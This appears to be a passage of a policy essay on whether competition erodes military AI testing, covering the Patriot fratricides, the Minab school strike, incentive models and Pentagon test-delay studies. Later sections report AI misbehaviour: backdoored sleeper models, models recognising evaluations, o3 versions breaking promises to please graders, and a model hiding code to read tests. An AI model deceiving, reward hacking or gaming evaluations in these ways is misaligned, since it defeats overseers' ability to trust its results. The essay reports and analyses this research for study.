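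Coe and Vaynman describe how badly a government can misread secrecy. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspections at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. But Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed the inspections because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam, which Washington was then trying to do. A state that hides its test results to protect its soldiers could similarly convince a rival that it has stopped testing, and the rival might cut its own tests in response.

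That is a plausible risk, but neither CNAS nor Coe and Vaynman give an example of a state that changed its own testing because a rival became more or less open. A rival with good spies would lose less when the reports stopped. The rival might also have read them mainly to find weaknesses and never felt reassured. Allies, legislators and the public usually have no spies, so they may lose more than the rival does.

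## Who pays when a military AI system fails?

According to the race-to-the-bottom argument, a state has less reason to test a military AI system if the system's failures mostly harm others, such as foreign civilians or third states, rather than the state itself. If the argument is right, we would expect armed forces to look harder for faults that kill their own soldiers than for faults that kill other people.

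| Who suffers | Example of a failure | What the state itself loses |
|---|---|---|
| Its own forces | A targeting aid misses a launcher, which then shells the army relying on the aid | Soldiers, equipment, perhaps a battle |
| An ally | An air defense system shoots down a friendly country's jet | Trust, and possibly the ally's help |
| Foreign civilians | The aid marks a bus as a launcher | A few shells, unless somebody makes it pay more |
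| Everyone | An AI adviser mistakes an exercise for an attack and recommends striking first | Possibly everything, along with its rival |

The rows can overlap. Stafford and colleagues mention cyberweapons that criminals stole from the US government, which endangered both Americans and people in other countries. They also distinguish risk compensation from moral hazard, where people take risks because somebody else will bear the harm. The prediction about testing is a case of moral hazard.

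### How the state's share changes testing time

A simple model illustrates how much the state's share of the harm could matter. The numbers are invented and don't describe any real weapon. A state chooses how many months, t, to test a system, and wants to minimize

a·L·p·exp(−kt) + r·t.

L is the total harm from a failure, and a is the share of it that the state bears. Without testing, the system fails with probability p. Testing removes faults at a rate k, and each month of delay costs the state r. The state should stop when another month of testing would save it only as much as the delay costs, which gives

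t = (1/k)·ln(a·L·p·k/r),

or no testing at all if a·L·p·k is no larger than r. With L = 1000, p = 0.2, k = 0.1 and r = 2, the results are:

| State's share of the harm | Testing | Remaining chance of failure | Expected harm to others | State's own expected cost, including delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 months | 2% | 0 | 66 |
| Half | 16 months | 4% | 20 | 52 |
| A fifth | 7 months | 10% | 80 | 34 |
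| A tenth | None | 20% | 180 | 20 |

Halving the state's share of the harm takes about seven months off the test, if the test is at least that long. Doubling r, the cost of delay, has the same effect. Suppose a rival's progress raises r from 2 to 4. A state that bears all the harm shortens its test from 23 months to 16, and expected harm rises by 20. A state that bears a fifth drops its test altogether, and expected harm rises by 100. Competitive pressure therefore adds the most harm where testing was already short. In Gan's model of three AI companies, the contest and the neglected harm similarly made each other worse.

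A state that bears only a small share of the harm from its military AI failures tests for less time even when it has no rival. A case in which a state tests badly because civilians bear the harm therefore confirms only one step of the race-to-the-bottom argument.

The share of the harm that a state bears matters more when testing finds faults slowly. If k is 0.05, as it might be for a machine-learning system whose faults are hard to find, a state that bears all the harm should test for 32 months, but a state that bears a fifth shouldn't test at all. The share matters less in a shared catastrophe. If a failure would be 100 times as bad, even a state that bears only half the harm should test for 62 months. But the model multiplies harm by probability, so a disaster that is 100 times as bad and 100 times less likely gets no extra testing.

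The model treats all faults alike, but a real army chooses which ones to look for. It could spend two years checking whether its targeting aid finds hidden launchers and an afternoon checking whether it mistakes buses for launchers. The state's share is therefore better defined for each kind of failure than for a whole system.

### When Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air defense system that can detect, classify and fire at incoming missiles with little human help. In 2003 it used programmed rules rather than machine learning, but it posed much the same problem of people trusting a fast machine. On March 23, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On April 2 another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between those dates, an American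 F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and fired at it, but nobody was hurt.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles were based on those found worldwide, and were much broader than necessary for the weapons Iraq was known to have. The equipment that identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed, and the Patriot crew had trained mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles.

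In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. The batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a tiny chance of misidentifying a friendly plane was dangerous. The panel recommended more human control over the system, with changes to its software, displays and training. Patriot units had already tightened their firing procedures after shooting down the Tornado, but a Patriot still shot down the F/A-18 later.

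That is roughly how the argument expects armed forces to respond to deaths on their own side. The argument fits the years before the war less well. The panel noted that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. One possible reason is that the US Army ran the batteries, while the pilots in danger mostly belonged to other services or other countries. A failure can harm a state without harming the organization that could have prevented it.

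### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an airstrike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and estimates a total of 157 to 168.

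The Airwars figures appear in the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), which also explains how the school could have become a target. The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. A US official said one analyst had apparently identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who developed targets didn't know.

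Some people knew that the intelligence was old. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check it again, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's target-development platform contained the alerts. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Israel in the first 24 hours. An extra hour of checking per target would have taken about 125 analysts one eight-hour shift. That seems a modest effort for a planned attack, although it might have been harder to find 125 qualified people.

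The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, created in late 2022 at the direction of Congress, had been updating the lists of schools, hospitals and mosques that US forces should not strike. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that this work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. But Bryant said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date, so the neglect began before the cuts.

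An unnamed official said in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault. President Trump said in June that he hadn't read the Pentagon's report and didn't think "it was us". According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released its findings as of November 26.

### What part did AI play?

American forces planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed ways to do it.

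*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) makes the clearest case against blaming AI, drawing on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. They said the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that analysts had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the site again a day or two before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. The software would have had a good chance of spotting the new walls and separate entrance, so on this account more use of AI might have saved the school. Nobody has established whether the reviewers asked for the comparison.

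Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because software using an old list can recommend a school that the list still describes as part of a base.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Louis Mosley, the head of its British and European business, told the BBC in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline that responsibility for using Maven's output must stay with the military. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, saying that AI made the campaign "substantially more productive". These positions are compatible,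 but together they give a supplier a reason to sell speed and leave the checking to its customer.

Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose Claude model helped power Maven, has said the same, though he admitted he didn't know whether or how the military used Claude to choose targets in Iran. This doesn't settle the matter, because a reviewer with hundreds of targets to approve may accept whatever is on the screen. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London told the BBC that such reliance on software was itself "a race to the bottom". In March, Hegseth's office referred a question about AI's role to US Central Command, which declined to comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

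Minab is good evidence that officials failed to check old intelligence, but for now it is weak evidence of an AI failure. It is still relevant to the argument because checking a target is a kind of safety work, and the people who skipped it were not the ones in danger. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made a similar point in a statement to the Human Rights Council (2026), saying that civilians suffer most in war even though they have no say in starting it.

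### How well do the two cases fit the prediction?

The two cases appear to fit the argument well. Within days of the Patriot shooting down the Tornado, units changed how they fired. After Minab, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gave it long-term status. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule required a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after the strike.

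The two cases differ less than they appear to. In both, people knew about a fault beforehand and didn't fix it. The Pentagon's silence after nine months is also weak evidence of a difference, since the British took more than a year to publish their Patriot inquiries. And changing the firing procedure of one weapon is much easier than correcting a target list that took decades to build.

A better comparison for the silence is the American drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Those victims were also foreign civilians, yet the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month. A state's response therefore depends on which government is in office and whether the war is still going on, as well as on who suffers. Admitting a mistake is more awkward while the fighting continues.

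Neither case provides much evidence about rivalry. "Expediency" at the start of a war suggests that officials thought delay would be harmful, which would raise r in the model. But they were in a hurry to hit Iran, and nothing in the reporting suggests that they skipped the check because China or anyone else was fielding similar software. Minab supports the claim that people check less when others suffer the consequences, but it doesn't show whether competition in AI makes this worse.

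### How some of the cost comes back

A state that kills foreign civilians can later pay compensation, but the amount depends a good deal on who the victims are and who can speak for them. In 1999 American forces relying on flawed intelligence bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. TRT World compares this with the school airstrike in Minab, and quotes George Tenet, then CIA director, telling Congress that upkeep of the agency's databases had suffered because its staff were spread thin. China was able to demand an apology and compensation, and the United States eventually paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. The families in Minab have no government behind them that Washington wants to satisfy. In June, Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026)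 was still calling for reparations.

Allies have more leverage, because they can run their own inquiries and keep their forces at home. When the Patriot killed two British airmen, Britain was supplying the second-largest force in the coalition, so the United States had a strong reason not to ignore its complaints.

The United States has so far faced few legal consequences for the Minab strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the strike violated the laws of war and was more than a "blameless mistake". A UN mission found grounds to believe it was a war crime. But a legal finding changes the consequences a government expects only if someone can enforce it, and nobody can readily prosecute the United States.

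Domestic politics has done somewhat more. Over 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth in March with questions about AI and the school. By June the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a bill that would limit his travel funds until he released the Minab investigation and other material. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in November's midterm elections. But those losses are poor evidence that voters punish civilian deaths, since the war also disrupted oil shipments and dragged on without a clear victory. Palantir may be under some pressure too. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's new focus on civilian protection to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington.

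The damage to reputation is real but hard to measure. Iran's footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing pins marked "#168", the official death toll, and its negotiators called themselves "Minab 168". An enemy's propaganda may not bother an American president much, but it could matter more to a government deciding whether to let American bombers use its bases.

If politics and diplomacy raise the state's share of the harm from a tenth to three tenths, the best testing time in the model rises from zero to 11 months, and the remaining chance of failure falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent. This only works if officials expect those consequences when they decide how much to test. If a government can keep an investigation secret until the public loses interest, the next officials will expect milder consequences.

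### A state's losses are not always its commanders' losses

The model treats a state as one decision-maker, but the person who shortens a test rarely bears the state's full share of the harm. If a program manager expects to move to another post in two years, most of the benefits of a 23-month test will go to their successor. The V-22's manager put a funding deadline ahead of completing the tests, even though the aircraft carried American troops.

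In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Eight years later the United States settled their families' claims for $61.8 million. The ship's captain, who did not pay any of the settlement, had by then received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his service in command.

Commanders may also face few consequences when their own side suffers. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that accidents caused 19 percent of American military deaths in Iraq and 16 percent in Afghanistan, and that senior officials tend to take notice when several accidents happen close together. Losses spread over time can seem normal. Armed forces sometimes respond much more strongly, as the US Navy did after losing submarines.

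Commanders do gain from activity that their superiors can count. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. American and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets after a month, and by July the head of Central Command was reportedly warning that the target list was mostly exhausted. An officer judged by the number of targets struck has a reason to hurry that the state as a whole may not share.

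### Don't armed forces want reliable weapons anyway?

Armies have a reason to prevent faults that also hurt them, such as wasting shells on buses, and for those faults this is a good answer to the race-to-the-bottom argument. Even the strike on the school used at least one Tomahawk missile, which costs roughly $2 million, on a building of no military value.

An attack can succeed by the army's standards and still kill the wrong people. The strikes in Minab hit at least five buildings in the compound. A commander who wanted to damage the base may have succeeded, and losing one missile on the school would hardly have changed that. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and State Department on protecting civilians, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". This is one expert's experience rather than a survey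 of contracts, but it is what the model would predict when a fault mostly harms people other than the buyer.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it made strikes less harmful to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the military began using AI. That doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since the number and kind of strikes can change for other reasons, but it counts against the idea that better targeting automatically protects civilians.

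A military can also want reliable weapons without knowing how to get them. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research organization, assessed the Pentagon's AI work at the request of Congress. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes RAND's conclusion that test procedures were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". The Pentagon had strong reasons to want its systems to work, but it lacked the means to check whether they did. Scharre adds that armed forces seldom get direct feedback on how they would do against a real opponent, whereas companies get it from the market every day. An army that wants a reliable targeting aid can therefore go for years without learning that the one it has is unreliable.

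## Why would hidden safety properties erode before visible reliability?

Soldiers notice within a day if a targeting aid keeps crashing, and within weeks if it misses many of the launchers in front of them. But they could use it for years without learning how it behaves in a sandstorm, or when an enemy disguises a truck as a launcher. Uptime and hit rate are part of the aid's visible reliability, the performance that users and commanders see in ordinary use. Its behavior in rare, new or hostile conditions is a hidden safety property, because ordinary use seldom reveals it. If pressure from a rival works as the argument predicts, a program will protect the aid's hit rate and save time by doing less to prepare it for sandstorms and decoys.

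### Effort goes where the rewards are

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill students in the basic skills the exams covered and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the exams didn't measure.

In their model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. The worker finds an hour of either task equally hard and is willing to put in some hours without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the worker doesn't mind how those hours are split and will follow the employer's wishes. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, the worker drops the other one completely. The best contract therefore has no bonus if the job is worthless without the unmeasured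 task.

Most people care a little about work that nobody measures. In a more general version of the model, effort on one task only partly displaces effort on the other. Leaving out risk, the best bonus for an hour of measured effort is

value of that hour − d × value of an hour of unmeasured effort,

where d is the number of unmeasured hours that each measured hour displaces. If a measured hour is worth 10, an unmeasured hour is worth 15, and d is one half, the best bonus is 2.5.

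Rivalry would raise the value of the measured hour, although the model doesn't include rivalry. If a rival makes an hour of visible progress worth 14 instead of 10, the best bonus rises from 2.5 to 6.5, and the worker spends less time on hidden safety. Even a defense ministry that fully understands the trade-off would accept this. A ministry that overlooks the displaced work would set the bonus at 14 and lose much more.

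A program manager with a fielding deadline faces a similar choice. Suppose the manager has 12 months to test the targeting aid and divides them between visible tests, such as a demonstration for generals on a clear day, and hidden ones, such as trials with fog and decoys. Suppose also that each doubling of the time spent on a kind of test is worth a fixed amount to the manager, which depends on how much superiors reward it. The manager then splits the time in proportion to those amounts. With invented numbers:

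| Situation | Value of visible to hidden tests | Months of visible tests | Months of hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months available | 1 to 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Deadline after 8 months | 1 to 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Deadline after 8 months, and superiors care more about the demonstration | 3 to 1 | 6 | 2 |

In this example, a deadline alone cuts both kinds of testing equally. The pressure cuts hidden testing more if it also changes what superiors reward. In the bottom row, the manager has dropped two thirds of the hidden tests, but the generals see as good a demonstration as before.

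Military program managers don't work on commission, so the bonus in the model has to represent promotion, funding and praise. The model assumes that superiors give these rewards for visible progress. The V-22's manager, who put a funding deadline ahead of finishing the tests, fits that assumption, but one manager is not much evidence. Holmstrom and Milgrom's own examples come from civilian business. For instance, electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure.

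An employer can protect an unmeasured task by restricting what else the worker may do, or by giving the task to somebody else. In the model, the employer does best by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and offering strong rewards only for the measurable job. The Pentagon's operational testing office roughly fits this design, because its staff don't answer to the officials who buy the weapon. But the separation helps less if the testers' superiors judge them by how quickly they finish.

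People can also fake a measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a state test in order to improve her own rating. Tests of steel for American submarines were also falsified.

### Rare failures take thousands of trials to rule out

Hidden faults would be easier to neglect even if nobody's career depended on the visible ones. Suppose a system works with probability R each time, whatever happened in earlier trials. It then passes n trials in a row with probability Rⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that it works at least 90 percent of the time, testers need enough clean trials that a worse system would pass them all less than 5 percent of the time:

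0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires 29 trials.

If one trial fails, they need 46 trials. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010) gives US Army statisticians the method and the same two counts, although the summary swaps the reliability and confidence percentages. Showing 99.9 percent reliability takes 2,995 clean trials, a figure also given in the documentation for the `reliability` software package.

The table shows how many clean trials are needed to demonstrate the minimum for each of the four safety levels that Khlaaf and Myers West list, and how long those trials would take at 20 field trials a week.

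| Safety level | Minimum reliability | Clean trials | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least strict) | 90% | 29 | 1.5 weeks |
| 2 | 99% | 299 | 15 weeks |
| 3 | 99.9% | 2,995 | 2.9 years |
| 4 (strictest) | 99.99% | 29,956 | 29 years |

An army that cuts a test from 600 trials to 60 still has a 99.8 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one trial in ten, but its chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one trial in 1,000 falls from 45 to 6 percent. The shorter test takes 27 fewer weeks, and commanders who judge the aid by its everyday performance would hardly notice the difference.

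For software that controls aircraft, the testing needed would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that failure rate, testers running one copy around the clock would expect to wait more than a million years for a single failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

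Each fault tends to take longer to find than the last, so fixing faults as they turn up doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, 11 percent of inputs caused a failure after programmers had removed two bugs, so testers would need about nine inputs to find the next. After six bugs had been removed, the failure rate was 0.08 percent, and finding the next would take about 1,300 inputs. Testers therefore tend to find the fewest faults in the last months of testing, which can make those months look the easiest to cut.

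Running enough trials is less of a problem for software that can be tested on recorded data, since a computer may get through 3,000 video clips overnight. But somebody has to check whether the answers are right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program.

The clips also have to resemble the conditions of the next war. The calculation fails if an enemy finds one image that fools the aid, because the enemy can then use that image every time.

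### What ordinary tests miss in AI

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) distinguishes an unreliable system, which makes mistakes while pursuing the right goal, from a misaligned one, which has learned the wrong goal. More trials may not solve misalignment, because a misaligned system can pass its tests when the wrong goal happens to produce the right behavior there. Making such a system more capable may make things worse, since a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things would get better at finding them.

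In one experiment that CNAS describes, people trained a robot arm to grasp objects, judging its performance through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. In another, an agent in a video game learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. Nobody could have told the two goals apart by testing the agent on those levels, however many trials it passed. A targeting aid trained on launchers parked beside tents could similarly learn to look for tents.

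CNAS argues that war is unusually likely to expose such errors because it constantly produces situations that the training did not cover. Enemies also try to create such situations. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until they received a particular trigger and then cause harm. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior survived further safety training. An army testing such a model would have little chance of finding the fault unless its tests happened to include the trigger.

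Some military officials have recognized the danger from attackers. Khlaaf and Myers West quote Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial AI models had "inherent security vulnerabilities". She did not recommend them for operational use.

Conduct in a crisis is even harder to test, because no defense ministry can stage real crises repeatedly. CNAS warns that a system trained to win battles might ignore the risk that a war escalates. The fear is plausible, but CNAS argues for it by analogy with experiments such as the coin game and doesn't measure how any military system behaves in a crisis.

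### Models that behave differently when tested

Large language models can behave differently in a test than in use, although testers usually assume that a system behaves the same way in both. According to CNAS, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time in some evaluations for misalignment, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with awareness of being tested.

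Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same awareness inside six openly available models. They built a measure from 16 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt addressed to a real user and one to an AI evaluator, and applied it to real conversations and to prompts from an honesty test. At the best point inside each model, the measure distinguished the two kinds of prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

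The models rarely mentioned that they had recognized a test. Another AI model, acting as a judge, found no sign of this awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses. Reading a model's answers is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has recognized a test. But the conversations and the test prompts also differed in topic and style, so the measure may have partly reflected those differences.

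It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues of 25 models, only five of which changed their compliance by more than 1 percent when they appeared to be observed. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that openly mentioning a test had little effect on a model's behavior, and Li and colleagues, who found that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. If Li and colleagues are right, an army should trust a model's safety results less than its hit rate.

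### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers train many AI models by having an automated grader score their answers. A model might learn to do what the developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

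The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so a copy's choice indicated whose preference it was following.

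Later versions sided more strongly with the grader, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their choices between users and OpenAI's leaders changed much less. Two of the four main sets showed only a small and uncertain increase, and the researchers don't know why.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

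| Version of o3 | If the documents had the grader reward finishing the task | If they had the grader reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A buyer who tested for honesty with a grader known to reward it would see only the right-hand column and choose the late version as more honest. But that version's honesty depends much more on what it has learned about the grader, a hidden property that a good test score can conceal.

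These were unfinished versions of o3 without safety training, not the model OpenAI released, and none of the tasks was military. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87 percent case.

Released models sometimes exploit their graders too. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated in that setup.

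A military buyer could make the problem worse by rejecting models whose written reasoning shows a plan to deceive. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers sometimes catch such plans there. CNAS warns that if governments reject models on this basis, developers may train them to stop writing the plans down without removing the behavior. Developers would then have incentives like those of Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers, with clean-looking reasoning as the measured task.

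### Few public tests cover military tasks

Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 54 benchmarking studies of large language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 percent of the total concerned defense, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

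CSIS argues that common benchmarks use clean data and clear questions, whereas a military staff works with missing information and an enemy trying to mislead it. CSIS wants AI tested like a junior staff officer, for instance on whether it can follow a commander's intent when orders are ambiguous. It has run one such benchmark, which uses real international crises to measure whether models lean toward escalation or cooperation.

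The count comes from a simple search of a public archive, so it leaves out classified tests. CSIS also has an interest in the gap because it is proposing its own defense benchmarks. The shortage has an innocent explanation, since most AI researchers don't work on defense, but it still gives developers less reason to improve military properties. CNAS notes that leading AI companies compete on visible measures of model superiority, with hundreds of billions of dollars in company value at stake. A company gains nothing in that competition from a model that handles decoys well if no benchmark includes decoys.

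### Does visible reliability really last longer?

Programs in a hurry also give up visible performance. The V-22's four crashes, for instance, were impossible to overlook. Some buyers will accept a crude weapon that breaks down often if it arrives in time. The Pentagon's willingness to accept "imperfect alignment" concerns a hidden property, but an army that needs drones next month may be just as willing to accept unreliable ones.

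War can also reveal hidden faults quickly. At the pace of the first day's strikes on Iran, a fault that occurs one time in 1,000 would appear about once a day. But someone still has to recognize the failure and trace it to the software, which is much more likely when the victims are the army's own soldiers.

The Patriot batteries in Iraq show how fast hidden safety properties can erode, and also that a fault can go uncorrected when it isn't hidden. A fault that struck twice in 41,000 sorties would have had only about a 2 percent chance of appearing in a 500-flight trial. But training exercises had already revealed the trouble with identifying friendly aircraft. Whether a fault is corrected seems to depend on whether it is visible to people who have both the power and a reason to correct it.

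Enemies will also look for hidden faults, and in a long war they will exploit the ones they find. An army whose targeting aid falls for decoys therefore soon learns about the problem and has a strong reason to fix it. In peacetime, an enemy that discovers such a weakness gains more by keeping it secret, so a system can have a clean record for years because nobody has yet had a reason to attack it.

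Recent evidence from commercial AI is mixed. According to CNAS, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were much better than earlier models but also especially prone to cheating on tasks. Later models from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less, even though the companies still competed fiercely. This counts against the idea that competition steadily erodes hidden safety properties, although some of the apparent improvement may come from models getting better at recognizing tests.

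### What data would show hidden properties eroding first?

The best evidence would come from repeatedly measuring hidden safety and visible reliability in the same military program. Testers would need to record the targeting aid's hit rate on clear days and its hit rate against decoys, using trials that the developers never see. If a rival then announced a similar aid, and performance against decoys fell while the clear-day hit rate held steady, that would be good evidence for the prediction. Comparing the program with a similar one that had no rival would help rule out other causes, such as a budget cut.

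The starting level matters because a property can't erode if it was never there. If an aid has always been easy to fool, that may be because nobody knows how to make it more robust. This weakness would be a reason to distrust the aid, but not evidence that a race had made it worse.

Records of canceled tests would be an easier substitute. The V-22 program skipped about two thirds of its tests for vortex ring state, but we would also need to know what share of its routine test flights it skipped.

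Neither CNAS nor CSIS provides such a comparison for a military AI system. Højmark and colleagues used the closest method, measuring the same tendency at several points in one training run, but the pressure in their study came from a grader, not a rival state. Armed forces may have better data in their own test records, but they have good reason to keep it secret.

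## How much does operational testing delay new weapons?

The race-to-the-bottom argument starts from the premise that safety work slows development. Since 2011, Pentagon officials have examined several times whether testing delays new weapons. They found that the tests themselves were seldom the main cause of delay. Far more often, the delay came from fixing faults that the tests revealed.

### What the Pentagon counted

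People who ran weapons programs had complained that testers added unnecessary cost and delay. Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, and Michael Gilmore, who led the operational testing office (DOT&E), replied in a joint memo, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011). Test officials had reviewed 40 programs with significant delays. Faults found in testing had delayed 37 of them. Testing itself had contributed to the delay in 7 but was never a principal cause. A separate team interviewed senior officials and found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned cost or delay.

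Later that year, Gilmore's *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* extended the review to 67 programs. For the largest study, DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2014 Update* (2014), the office considered 320 programs it oversaw and chose 115 that were at least six months late and had a full-rate production date after 2000. Their delays ran from six months to 15 years. A draft appendix to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2017 Update* (2018) lists the causes program by program, and the last row of the table below counts its Army and Navy entries.

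| Study | Late programs | Problems conducting tests | Faults found by tests | Testing the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 40 | 7 (18%) | 37 (93%) | 0 |
| December 2011 | 67 | 8 (12%) | 56 (84%) | 1 |
| 2014 | 115 | 26 (23%) | 87 (76%) | 0 |
| 2017 draft, Army and Navy | 87 | 26 (30%) | 68 (78%) | 0 |

Most programs had more than one cause of delay. In 2014, for example, 72 of the 115 also had trouble with funding, schedules or management, and 61 had trouble with manufacturing, software development or quality control.

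A typical problem in conducting tests was that something needed for the test was unavailable. The Navy in particular often had to wait for ships or targets. Such problems affected 16 of the Navy's 43 late programs in 2014, compared with 10 of the other 72 late programs. By the 2017 draft, the Navy's count had risen to 22 of 48.

The four rows agree well, but they aren't independent, because many of the same programs appear in every study. The classification also took some judgment. Testing alone had delayed only one program, an Army command network whose test slipped by a year because the unit due to run it had deployed. In 2014 the office listed a second cause for that program, so the count of programs delayed only by testing went back to zero.

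### Test time and repair time

The Army's Shadow drone illustrates the difference between delay from running a test and delay from the problems it reveals. Its operational test began in April 2001, and two aircraft crashed in the first two days. Testers stopped to investigate, resumed, and lost two more. The Army repeated the test a year later and approved full-rate production in September 2002, 12 months late. The drone's poor reliability caused that delay, although someone looking only at the schedule would have blamed the test.

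Suppose a targeting aid needs a four-month operational test. The test has a 50 percent chance of revealing a serious fault, which takes ten months to repair. These numbers are invented, but a 50 percent chance of a fault isn't unrealistic. Of 52 systems on which DOT&E reported to Congress between 2006 and 2011, only 26 met their reliability requirement. The army then has three options:

| What the army does | Average delay | Chance of fielding the fault | Does the army know about it? |
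|---|---|---|---|
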